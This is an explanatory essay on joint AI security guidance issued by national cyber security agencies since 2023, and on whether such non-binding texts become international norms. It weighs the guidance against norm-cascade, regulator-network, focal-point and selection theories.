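# How Joint Documents on AI Security by National Agencies Become International Norms

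## What joint agency documents on AI security are

Joint agency documents on AI security are public recommendations that the cyber security and intelligence agencies of two or more countries issue together for organisations that build, deploy or buy AI systems. AI security means protecting those systems, their data and their models from attack and misuse. It is narrower than AI safety, which also covers harm without an attacker. The documents are usually called joint guidance, and nobody has a legal duty to follow them. Normally one lead agency holds the draft, collects comments and decides when the text is ready. The other agencies co-seal it, which means they add their names and emblems to signal endorsement. Co-sealing creates no legal duty either. Agencies have published at least ten of these documents since November 2023.

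### The 2023 Guidelines

The model case is the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development (the 2023 Guidelines), published on 27 November 2023. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led their development, working with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, published the same day, the NCSC called them the first of their kind to be agreed globally.

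Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries took part in the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The countries were the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) and Australia, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, Israel, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea. The US supplied three agencies, Estonia, Japan and Poland two each, and the other countries one each. The opening page of the guidelines lists all 23 agencies, but the press announcement lists only 22 because it leaves out Poland's digital ministry.

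The agencies wrote mainly for "providers", meaning any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A retailer that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model and the firm that trained the model are therefore both providers. CISA stressed that the recommendations apply to all types of AI systems, not only the most advanced models, but "AI" here means machine learning, so older rule-based software is not covered. The agencies also encouraged data scientists, managers and the people responsible for an organisation's risks to read the text.

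The individual recommendations all reflect the agencies' view that providers should be responsible for the security of everyone further down the supply chain, because users of an AI system usually cannot see enough of it to judge its risks. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell its users what the risk is and how to use the component safely.

The recommendations follow the life of a system through four stages. One from each gives the flavour:

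- Secure design: scan any model that comes from a third party and open it in an isolated environment. A file of model weights can carry hidden code that runs when someone loads it, so providers should treat it like any other untrusted software.
- Secure development: document each model and dataset, including where the training data came from, what the model is for, its limits and the ways it may fail. The agencies suggest a software bill of materials (a structured list of a product's components) as one possible format.
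- Secure deployment: compute a cryptographic hash of the model files as soon as training ends, and share it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. If a customer recomputes it and gets a different result, the file has changed since the provider released it.
- Secure operation and maintenance: log the prompts and other inputs that a system receives, within the limits of privacy law, so that investigators can work out what happened after an attack.

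The NCSC and its partners supply this guidance "as is" and accept no liability for its use beyond what the law requires. They also warn that not every recommendation will suit every organisation.

### The agencies

Readers who know these bodies only from their logos may not realise how different they are. The ones that appear most often on joint guidance are these:

- The NCSC (UK) belongs to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It advises companies and does not regulate them.
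- CISA (US) is a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security. It can issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must obey. They do not bind private companies.
- The National Security Agency, or NSA (US), is a signals intelligence service. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center works on AI guidance.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation, or FBI (US), is a police force with a domestic intelligence role.
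- The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) sits inside the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals intelligence agency.
- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security belongs to the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency.
- New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) belongs to the Government Communications Security Bureau, which also does signals intelligence.
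- ANSSI (France) is a civilian agency under the prime minister, with supervisory powers over operators of critical services.
- The Federal Office for Information Security, or BSI (Germany), is a civilian agency under the interior ministry. It too supervises critical infrastructure.
- The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore is a civilian body that regulates the owners of critical information infrastructure.

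In four of the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), the national cyber security centre is part of an intelligence service. Civilian bodies are more common elsewhere, though South Korea signed the 2023 Guidelines through its National Intelligence Service. Any regulatory power a signatory has comes from national law and mostly concerns critical infrastructure or government networks. Signing a joint document does not add to that power, so the French and German agencies gained no authority over AI providers when they signed in 2023.

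An agency's prominence on these documents also does not reliably indicate its influence within its own government. CISA co-developed the 2023 Guidelines, but three years later the White House left it out of its AI task force, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

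### How joint guidance differs from its neighbours

Lawyers use "soft law" to mean written commitments or recommendations meant to guide conduct without binding anyone. Joint guidance, threat advisories and leaders' declarations are all soft law, but they have different authors and audiences. Standards, regulations and treaties differ even more from joint guidance.

| Type | Author | Addressee | Legal force |
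|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Agencies of two or more countries | Organisations that build, deploy or buy AI systems | None |
| Threat advisory | One or more agencies, in response to attacks | People who defend networks | None |
| Leaders' declaration | Heads of state or government, sometimes with companies | The signatories themselves | None; a political promise |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Manufacturers, providers and testers | Voluntary unless a law or contract relies on it |
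| Regulation | A legislature, or a body with delegated powers | Everyone within its scope | Binding, usually with penalties |
| Treaty | States | The states that ratify it | Binding under international law |

Guidance and threat advisories are the hardest types to tell apart, because both list things to do. They differ in what prompts them, which for an advisory is a current threat. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 1 December, first describes incidents in which attackers used software whose AI agents automate parts of a break-in. CISA had responded to numerous cases in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The alert advises all readers to reduce internet exposure, patch quickly and rehearse their response to an incident. It also refers them to a CISA directive, which is binding on federal agencies,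 as a framework for deciding what to patch first.

That alert was barely a joint product, since CISA credits only one foreign contributor, the Canadian centre. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued their own warnings within about a week. Separate warnings about the same threat are coordination at most, because joint guidance requires a single text published under several agencies' names.

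A leaders' declaration differs in that its signatories make promises about their own actions, and this difference matters more for the rest of the subject. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed one in Paris, together with ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four civil society signatories. The text, available as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits them, for instance, to set up a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.

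The 23 agencies behind the 2023 guidelines promised very little about their own conduct. Almost their only promise, reported by Claire W in the NCSC blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, was that the NCSC and CISA would review the text regularly. The rest was advice to organisations that did not sign. Seventeen companies, universities and institutes, including Google and OpenAI, contributed to the drafting, but this did not commit them to following the recommendations. Alejandro Mayorkas, then US secretary of homeland security, called the result "an historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting customers, but the agreement was among governments. The number of seals on such a document therefore measures endorsement, not uptake, which is the use of the recommendations by the organisations they address.

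Binding instruments on AI include the EU's AI Act, which is a regulation, and the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024. Soft law can also move closer to binding law. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* links to the 2023 Guidelines, and the voluntary code it explains later became the basis of a European Standard.

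### The main documents since 2023

The 2023 Guidelines were for people who make AI systems, and later documents addressed those who use and deploy them. Two months after the Guidelines, Australia led the publication of advice on using AI systems, which CISA (2024) announced to American readers. In April 2024 the NSA's AI centre worked with six agencies, listed in CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), on advice for organisations that deploy systems built by others. The subjects then became more specialised. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) covers the data used to train and run AI systems. A later document, which the NSA (2025) joined, covers AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. In May 2026 CISA (2026) and five other agencies covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with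 some autonomy.

Many of these documents come from the Five Eyes countries, though not always from all five. Daily Security Review's *U.S. and Allies Release Security Guidance to Protect AI Models from Tampering* lists American, British, Australian and New Zealand authors for the data guide, but none from Canada, the fifth member. France works partly through other partnerships, and ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* includes two AI documents that do not appear in the American notices.

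| Date | Document | Lead | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Nov 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | NCSC (UK), with CISA (US) | 23 agencies, 18 countries |
| 23 Jan 2024 | Engaging with Artificial Intelligence | ASD's ACSC (Australia) | At least 11 agencies, 8 countries |
| 15 Apr 2024 | Deploying AI Systems Securely | NSA (US) | 7 agencies, 5 countries |
| 22 May 2025 | AI Data Security | US agencies (CISA, NSA, FBI) | At least 6 agencies, 4 countries |
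| 11 Aug 2025 | Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust | ANSSI (France), as joint lead | No count on ANSSI's list |
| 3 Dec 2025 | Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology | CISA (US) and ASD's ACSC (Australia) | Both leads, the NSA and others |
| 1 May 2026 | Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services | Probably NSA (US) and ASD's ACSC (Australia) | 6 agencies, 5 countries |
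| 13 May 2026 | Software Bill of Materials for AI | ANSSI (France), as joint lead | No count on ANSSI's list |
| 22 June 2026 | Five Eyes call to action on frontier AI | None named | Agency heads, 5 countries |

In the entry on AI agents, "probably" marks an inference about which agencies led the document. The NSA describes CISA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British centres as the "other agencies co-sealing" it, so the NSA and the Australians are the likely leads.

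The same document can have different dates in different countries. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) has an issue date of 21 July, almost twelve weeks after the American release of the same guidance. The June statement has two dates because of time zones. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) puts it on Monday 22 June in Washington, while the NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* dates it 23 June. Agency heads issued that statement as a call to action, so it is closer in form to a leaders' declaration than to a technical manual.

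Some publications are borderline cases for the table. The NSA released a joint information sheet on the AI supply chain, which covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services, according to Digital Watch's summary, *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. Foreign agencies and companies helped develop it, but CISA issued it through its own public-private partnership. In 2026 ASD announced guidance on agentic AI harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what it can do.

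### Four tests of a norm

A norm is a shared expectation of proper conduct. The people who are supposed to change their behavior and those who watch them must hold that expectation, so publishing a text does not create a norm, even if the document carries the emblems of 23 agencies. Four tests help to tell whether a document has created one.

1. Adoption: actors outside the original group take it up as their own. A government that did not sign in 2023 would count, as would a standards body or a company. A signatory that reposts the text on its own website would not.
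2. Citation: people give the document as a reason for what they do. A hospital that turns down a supplier, and points to the recommendation on documenting training data, is citing it in this sense. A link in a reading list is much weaker evidence.
3. Practice: the organisations that the document addresses do what it recommends, whether or not anyone is checking.
4. Criticism: when a provider departs from the recommendations, customers, competitors or governments object and treat the departure as a fault. The provider's reply is informative too, because a company that offers an excuse has accepted that it owed one.

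A document can pass some of these tests and fail others. A standards body may copy a text that no company then follows, which is adoption without practice. Practice without adoption is harder to identify, because the agencies aligned the 2023 Guidelines closely with practices already set out in older documents, including the Secure Software Development Framework of the US standards agency NIST. A provider that keeps careful records of its software components may have learned to do so from those documents, or from its own engineers, years before the Guidelines appeared in November 2023. Practice is therefore stronger evidence of a document's influence when providers also cite the document or changed their behaviour after it appeared.

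## How a text without legal force can change behaviour

A company that ignores the 2023 Guidelines breaks no law. Scholars of international relations and law have identified several ways such a text could still change what companies do, though some doubt that it changes much. These accounts differ on who will follow a text first and which recommendations they will pick, so evidence can in principle decide between them.

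### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how a norm spreads from a few states to most of them. They divide the process into three stages:

- Emergence: "norm entrepreneurs", people or organisations with strong views about proper conduct, persuade a first group of states. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, did this for the idea that armies should treat medics and the wounded as neutral. Entrepreneurs usually need an organisation to work from, and Dunant helped to found what became the Red Cross.
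- Cascade: other states imitate the leaders. Their governments want to look legitimate at home and abroad, to belong, and to think well of themselves.
- Internalisation: people stop arguing about the norm and follow it out of habit. Professional training does much of this work, as when medical schools teach doctors to put life first.

Many norms never get past the first stage, emergence. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point between emergence and cascade rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. One of their two main examples is women's suffrage. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of the total at the time, to adopt it, and all of them did so under strong pressure from campaigners at home. Some 48 countries followed in the next twenty years, and domestic pressure mattered much less. The ban on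 land mines spread faster. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 that had signed the Ottawa treaty by December.

If AI security guidance spreads this way, the early signatories should be countries where somebody was already pressing for it. Later, agencies in countries with no AI industry or domestic debate should start to join, and new signatories should join at a faster pace.

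The 2023 Guidelines are far from reaching a third of states. The United Nations has 193 members, so the threshold is 65. Cyber security agencies from 18 countries signed, which is 9.3 per cent of the membership, and another 47 countries would have to join. Even 18 is a generous count, because an agency's signature does not show that the rest of its government has adopted the Guidelines.

The threshold is only a rough guide. Finnemore and Sikkink call it a tentative hypothesis and admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict it. They also argue that some states matter more than others, and they call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 counted for more than the support of a country that had never made or used any. By this measure, the 2023 signatories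 seem to matter more than their 9.3 per cent share suggests, since they include the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. But they do not include China, which also has several major developers. The norm could still spread without China, as the land-mine norm spread even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

### Counting companies instead of states

A more basic problem with applying the one-third rule here is that Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about norms for the conduct of states. A government changes its own conduct when it adopts women's suffrage, but signing AI guidance does not change how anyone trains a model. The number of signatories could therefore rise from 18 to 193 without making any AI system more secure.

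It makes more sense to count companies, but how much each one counts depends on the recommendation. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and thousands of others build products on top of them. Only a model's developer can follow the advice to compute a cryptographic hash of its files when training ends. If a few large developers published their hashes, everybody who downloads their models could check the files, so the tipping point might be three or four companies. But each organisation that runs a system has to log prompts for itself, so no small group of companies could make that practice widespread alone.

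Finnemore and Sikkink note an exception, described by the political scientist Paul Wapner, in which environmental campaigners directly pressured polluting companies. One such campaign opposed the clamshell containers in which McDonald's sold its sandwiches.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that companies and civil society take part in AI diplomacy, but that states keep the decisive say over non-binding commitments, from setting the agenda to implementation. Only a few states take part actively and continuously.

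### Building a norm on purpose

Finnemore later wrote *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016) with the lawyer Duncan Hollis. They complain that governments treat norms as products, with officials negotiating over what a norm should say and neglecting how anyone would come to accept it. They break a norm down into four ingredients, which the 2023 Guidelines have to very different degrees.

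A norm affects only people who identify with the group it applies to. A retailer with a customer-service chatbot is a "provider" under the 2023 Guidelines, but it probably does not see itself as one. Identity matters for governments too. In *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, Finnemore (2017) argues that states feel some pull from UN processes because they identify with the UN. The 18 signatories are mostly Western countries or their allies, and governments that do not identify with them have less reason to care what they agreed.

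Behaviour is the second ingredient, and norms can prescribe it more or less specifically. Exact rules are the most specific, such as the direction to write web pages in Unicode characters. Standards applied after the event, such as the US Federal Trade Commission's demand for "reasonable" security, are less specific, and broad principles are the least specific.

Another factor is propriety, the ground on which people regard the conduct as right. Law can provide that ground, but so can professional standards and culture. Security agencies are at a disadvantage here. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to bypass the security features of a terrorist's iPhone, and Apple refused, in keeping with a Silicon Valley culture that values security and privacy. The FBI eventually paid an outside party to get into the phone. Nine years later the FBI was among the agencies that published the joint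 guide to AI data security, and some of the engineers who should follow that guide will remember the dispute.

The last ingredient is collective expectations, meaning that members of the group must share the norm and know that others share it. They do not have to share the reasons. Finnemore and Hollis give the example of telling a software maker about a flaw in its product before publicising it. Companies support the practice to protect their income, some researchers follow it for the reward money, others see it as a duty, and governments support it for national security. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. This helps joint guidance, since an intelligence agency and an AI company can want the same precaution without agreeing on anything else.

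Finnemore and Hollis list three tools for spreading a norm: incentives, persuasion and socialisation, meaning drawing newcomers into a group's ways. Agencies that publish voluntary guidance have few incentives to offer, so they depend on the other two. Persuasion includes framing, which means defining what the problem is and who should solve it. Frames are hard to dislodge, so whoever sets one first has an advantage. The 2023 Guidelines made security mainly the provider's job. If frames do persist, later documents will probably keep that division of responsibility even where their technical advice changes.

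Finnemore and Hollis's best example of a norm spreading quickly is the one against hacking foreign companies for commercial advantage. The United States charged five Chinese army officers in May 2014, partly to stop the practice from becoming normal through repetition. China agreed with the United States to renounce it in September 2015, Britain and China made a similar deal in October, and the G20 endorsed the ban in November, about two months after the first agreement. Governments endorsed the norm while experts were still arguing about whether China had stopped the hacking. Finnemore and Hollis also warn that when people deliberately try to create norms, failure "may even be the dominant outcome".

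### Regulators who copy one another

In *A New World Order* (2004), the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter argues that the parts of a state act abroad separately, with regulators, judges and legislators dealing directly with their foreign counterparts. They exchange information, help one another with enforcement and bring their rules closer together, often without a treaty. *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002), Kal Raustiala's study of such networks in securities, competition and environmental regulation, found that powerful regulators tend to export their methods to weaker ones through training, technical help and example.

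Joint guidance would change the behaviour of the agencies first, roughly as follows. A lead agency circulates a draft, and specialists in other agencies comment on it and learn the reasoning behind it. They then use that reasoning in their own national advice, in training courses and in conversations with companies. Companies notice the change only when officials begin to ask them new questions.

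The effect on companies is therefore likely to be strongest where a signatory also supervises them. Operators of critical services in France and Germany, for example, have reason to learn what ANSSI and the BSI now expect. National documents are also likely to begin sharing wording and structure, first among agencies that already work closely together. Data on which agencies sign together can be used to test some of these predictions.

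Pierre-Hugues Verdier argues in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) that regulators in international networks struggle to keep to agreements that seriously harm domestic interests, because they answer to politicians and industries at home. The history of international banking rules suggests the same. A network of cyber security agencies can agree fairly easily that developers should document their models, but it would have much more trouble with a recommendation that delayed a national champion's product.

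### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which Slaughter co-wrote, introduced the three independent scales usually used to describe how law-like an arrangement is. The 2023 Guidelines score low on two and somewhere in the middle on the third.

| Dimension | Meaning | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | A legal commitment binds the parties | Low | Signatories took on no legal duty, and the agencies offer the text "as is" |
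| Precision | The rules define the required conduct unambiguously | Low to moderate | Some recommendations describe a specific action; others leave most of the choice to the reader |
| Delegation | Third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rules and to settle disputes | Low | No outside body monitors providers or rules on what the text means |

The 2023 Guidelines vary in precision. An outsider can check whether a company computed and shared a hash, but almost any training session would satisfy the advice to raise staff awareness of threats and risks. Such vague advice lowers the precision score. The agencies' warning that not every recommendation suits every organisation lowers it further, because a provider can always reply that a particular item did not apply to it. The promise by the NCSC and CISA to review the text does little to raise the score for delegation, because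 they are the original drafters and not a third party.

Abbott and colleagues place technical standards in a category with low obligation, high precision and low delegation. They place the G7 in the next category down, which is low on all three. The 2023 Guidelines fall between the two.

A soft text with low scores has advantages. Governments can agree on it sooner and give up less control over their own policy. They can also revise it more easily when they turn out to be wrong, which is useful in a field that changes as fast as AI. The scores also don't predict compliance. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could test whether more law produces more compliance.

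The scores do show what happens when a provider departs from the text. A critic cannot point to a legal breach. The two sides may well disagree about what a vague recommendation meant, and nobody can settle the argument.

An arrangement's precision and legal force can also change over time. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. Guidance on AI can become precise first and binding later, if a standards body adds detail to the recommendations and a legislature then makes them compulsory.

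### Texts that people use because others do

A text sometimes needs no authority to change behaviour. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station. It was no better a meeting place than many others, except that each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

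The internet depends on a similar expectation. Finnemore and Hollis point out that nobody has to use TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data online. People use it because they want to reach everyone else who does.

An invented example shows how a joint document could have the same effect. Suppose documenting a model in a recommended format takes a provider 10 units of work, and a customer who accepts that format saves the provider 40 units of work on questionnaires. Let p be the provider's estimate of the chance that the customer will accept it. The provider can expect to save work overall if 40p is greater than 10, so p must be above 25 per cent. A document backed by 23 agencies does not change either amount of work, but it may raise the provider's estimate from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, and the provider will then use the format. As more providers use it, more customers learn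 to ask for it, and p continues to rise.

Agencies can spoil the effect by recommending several formats. By the same calculation, each format then has a smaller chance of acceptance, and all of them may stay below one quarter. This is a practical worry because there are already many joint documents on AI security.

Focal points only help with coordination problems, where a company benefits from following the text once others do. Thorough security testing often doesn't fit this description, because a provider that expects its rivals to spend three months on tests may be more tempted to skip its own and release first. If the focal-point account is right, companies should converge on documentation formats and ways to report flaws, and be slower to adopt the expensive recommendations.

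### The selection objection

The accounts so far all assume that the text makes some difference. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the classic reason for doubt in their critique of what they called the managerial school, which included the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. The managerialists had found that states comply with most treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They attributed failures to comply to unclear wording, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation, technical help and openness.

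Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states largely comply with treaties, but not the conclusion drawn from this. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district without cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her own orchestras switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only show that they picked easy commitments.

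The important measure is therefore an agreement's "depth", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many well-known agreements are shallow. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at existing levels. Its successor allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Even the Montreal Protocol, a very precise agreement, came after most of the emissions cuts it required had already been made.

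Downs and his co-authors then use a model of tariffs to argue that deep agreements need enforcement. Two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to reduce them. Each would gain by keeping its own tariff high while the other's falls, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts get deeper. Call the one-off gain from cheating G, and the loss in each later period of retaliation L. Retaliation lasts for n periods, and a discount factor d makes later losses count for less. Cheating does not pay as long as

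G ≤ L × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

In their example, d is 0.95, and two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only 37.19 per cent, because the sum in brackets never exceeds 19.

Ignoring joint guidance brings no retaliation, so n = 0. The right-hand side of the formula is then zero and the condition becomes G ≤ 0, which means companies will follow a recommendation only if they have nothing to gain by ignoring it.

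The history of the 2023 Guidelines gives this objection considerable support. Developers helped draft the text and could have steered it towards things they already did. The agencies also kept close to older documents, including NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which already called for software producers to give buyers a way to check that a release is intact, for example by publishing hashes. The closer a text is to existing practice, the less behaviour it can change, although Finnemore and Sikkink would see the overlap as an advantage because new norms may spread more easily when they fit existing ones.

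### Replies to the objection

Some of the best replies to Downs and colleagues start from their own concessions. They accept that their argument "fizzles" if serious conflicts of interest are rarer than game theorists assume. The argument barely applies to problems of pure coordination, so it leaves the focal-point account mostly intact. They also concede that a few deep agreements had no provisions for enforcement, including the START treaty, which cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent. But they doubt that START was as deep as it looks, because depth is measured against what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaty, and the Soviet Union collapsed.

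They also say that enforcement need not come from a central authority, which matters more for AI guidance. If hospitals and banks refuse to buy from providers that cannot document their models, those providers suffer a loss in each period the refusal lasts. In the formula, n is then above zero even though no government has punished anyone. Recommendations that a customer can check before signing a contract have the best chance of being followed.

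Finnemore and Hollis reply that an insincere promise can gain force over time because other people quote it. The Soviet Union signed the non-binding Helsinki Final Act in 1975 with no sincere intention of honouring its passages on human rights. Campaigners could then cite a document the Soviet Union had signed, and they founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch, to hold governments to it. This reply is weaker for AI guidance because the companies that should change their conduct mostly promised nothing, so critics can usually quote only the agencies.

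Another reply is that compliance is the wrong measure. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes between conforming to a rule and changing behaviour because of it. If 95 per cent of providers already do what a recommendation says, compliance is high even though the text has achieved nothing. A demanding recommendation that raises the share from 10 to 40 per cent has a large effect, although most providers still ignore it. This only partly answers the managerial school's critics, because someone still has to show that the text caused the rise.

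The objection is therefore strong against any claim that rests on compliance alone, especially if the recommendations come from ordinary software security. It is weaker where a recommendation solves a coordination problem or customers can punish a provider for ignoring it. Evidence against the objection would have to show providers adopting costly measures that few had taken before November 2023.

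### Telling the accounts apart

More than one mechanism can operate at once, and different recommendations in the same document may spread in different ways, so each row of the table is best applied to one recommendation at a time where possible. The table has no row for the three scales of legalisation because they describe a text and do not explain why people follow it.

| Mechanism | Observable sign | What would refute it |
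|---|---|---|
| Norm cascade (Finnemore and Sikkink) | After a slow start, countries join quickly, including some with no domestic campaign | Critical states and a third of all states have joined, but the pace stays slow and each newcomer still needs pressure at home |
| Deliberate norm-building (Finnemore and Hollis) | Companies describe themselves as responsible for their users' security and give excuses when they fall short | Companies praise the text, depart from it without explanation, and nobody objects |
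| Regulator networks (Slaughter, Raustiala) | Signatory agencies reuse the advice at home, and the companies they supervise change first | Signatories' national advice stays the same, or agencies outside the network change theirs just as fast |
| Focal point (Schelling) | Companies converge on one format, mainly where compatibility matters | Companies keep using many formats even after they come to expect others to use the recommended one |
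| Selection (Downs and colleagues) | Companies follow the recommendations that they already followed or that pay for themselves | Companies adopt costly measures because of the text, with no penalty in prospect from governments or customers |

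## Choosing who signs and in which forum

A lead agency's choice of partners affects how its document can spread. Two regulators can change what officials tell companies in their own countries, but a text works as a focal point only if providers and customers in many countries expect one another to know it. The table compares the lead's five main options. Trust means trust among the signatories, and the speed ratings are rough because they depend mainly on how many agencies have to approve the text.

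| Forum | Speed | Trust | Precision | Reach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agencies | Fast | High | High | 2 countries | Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust |
| Five Eyes | Fast | Very high | Fairly high | 5 countries | Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | About nine months | High | High on a narrow subject | 7 countries and the EU | Software Bill of Materials for AI |
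| Wide one-off coalition | Varies with the lead agency and the deadline | Mixed | Usually lower | 18 or 19 countries so far | 2023 Guidelines |
| United Nations | Slow | Low | Low | 193 countries | General Assembly resolution on AI, March 2024 |

### The five options

France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI wrote a joint paper on zero trust for large language models (LLMs). Zero trust means designing systems to check every request, even one from inside the network. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises the advice as limiting the system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and keeping the critical ones under human supervision. With two signatories, each agency needs only the other's approval, and these two had already published a paper together on AI coding assistants in 2024. But having only two signatories limits the paper's reach, because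 their emblems will mean little to a developer in California.

The Five Eyes countries already share intelligence, so their specialists can discuss attacks that they could not describe to a wider group. But some of the advice in their 2026 guidance on AI agents did not need secret evidence. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) suggests that organisations look for lower-risk ways to handle repetitive tasks, or drop low-value processes altogether.

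The same group can also issue a warning at short notice. In June 2026 its agency heads warned that the most advanced AI models could overcome current cyber security expertise within months. A forum that takes nine months to produce a document would be poorly suited to such an urgent warning. But CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* called the members "spy partners" in its headline, and governments or engineers who distrust intelligence services may discount the group's recommendations.

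The G7 group is slower and more regular. Italy set it up during its 2024 presidency, and the chair passes each year with the presidency, as ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group* explains. Its members are the heads of the national cyber security agencies or their equivalents, who can therefore commit their agencies without going through foreign ministries for each technical point. The group worked on its software bill of materials for AI from August 2025 to February 2026 and published it in May (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). An earlier paper had set out only broad headings, so this work filled in the detail under each one.

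A wide one-off coalition brings in countries that belong to none of these groups. Examples are the 2023 Guidelines and ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach*, which 19 agencies from 18 other countries co-signed for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Ten of the 19 countries, including France, had also signed the 2023 Guidelines. The other nine, among them India, Ireland and the Netherlands, had not signed the Guidelines but endorsed an analysis that expressly builds on them. This is some evidence of adoption outside the original group, though not strong evidence, because the signatories offer the text only as a contribution to discussions.

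Summits help such coalitions by giving them a deadline. The 2023 Guidelines came out soon after Britain's AI Safety Summit, as UKAuthority's *UK government backs guidelines for secure AI* noted. But after the summit, no standing group is responsible for keeping the text up to date.

Partners may also describe the same text differently. In the French-led paper, the agencies advise readers to "limit" the use of AI to automate critical actions on other systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence*, a web page that summarises the paper, uses "prohibiting" instead. A hospital that reads only the Canadian page will find a much stricter rule.

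A large group can still produce precise text. In July 2026, CISA and 17 partners from 14 countries, including the United States, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. It specifies individual data fields, such as the hash of each software component and the name of the tool that produced the list. Eighteen agencies can agree more easily on a data field than on how much autonomy an AI system should have, so the subject may affect precision as much as the number of signatories does.

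At the UN almost every government has a say, so the text has to be acceptable to all of them. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI for sustainable development, which the United States had proposed. Natorski quotes its warning that "improper or malicious" design and use of AI systems could pose risks. That wording is too general for an engineer to test a product against. The UN does offer legitimacy, since a government that took part in the negotiations will find it harder to dismiss the result as other countries' rules.

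The lead also has to decide which body to ask in each country. The Netherlands signed the French-led paper through both its cyber security centre and its general intelligence service, Malta through its digital innovation authority, and Poland through a research institute. These bodies have very different powers over companies. A lead that wants the text to affect providers should prefer an agency that supervises or advises them, even if another would reply faster.

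### A coalition that grew by revision

A lead agency can revise its list of signatories after it first publishes a document. In April 2023 CISA published a guide on "secure by design" software, asking manufacturers to take more responsibility for their customers' security. The guide had nine partners: the FBI, the NSA, two agencies from New Zealand and one each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

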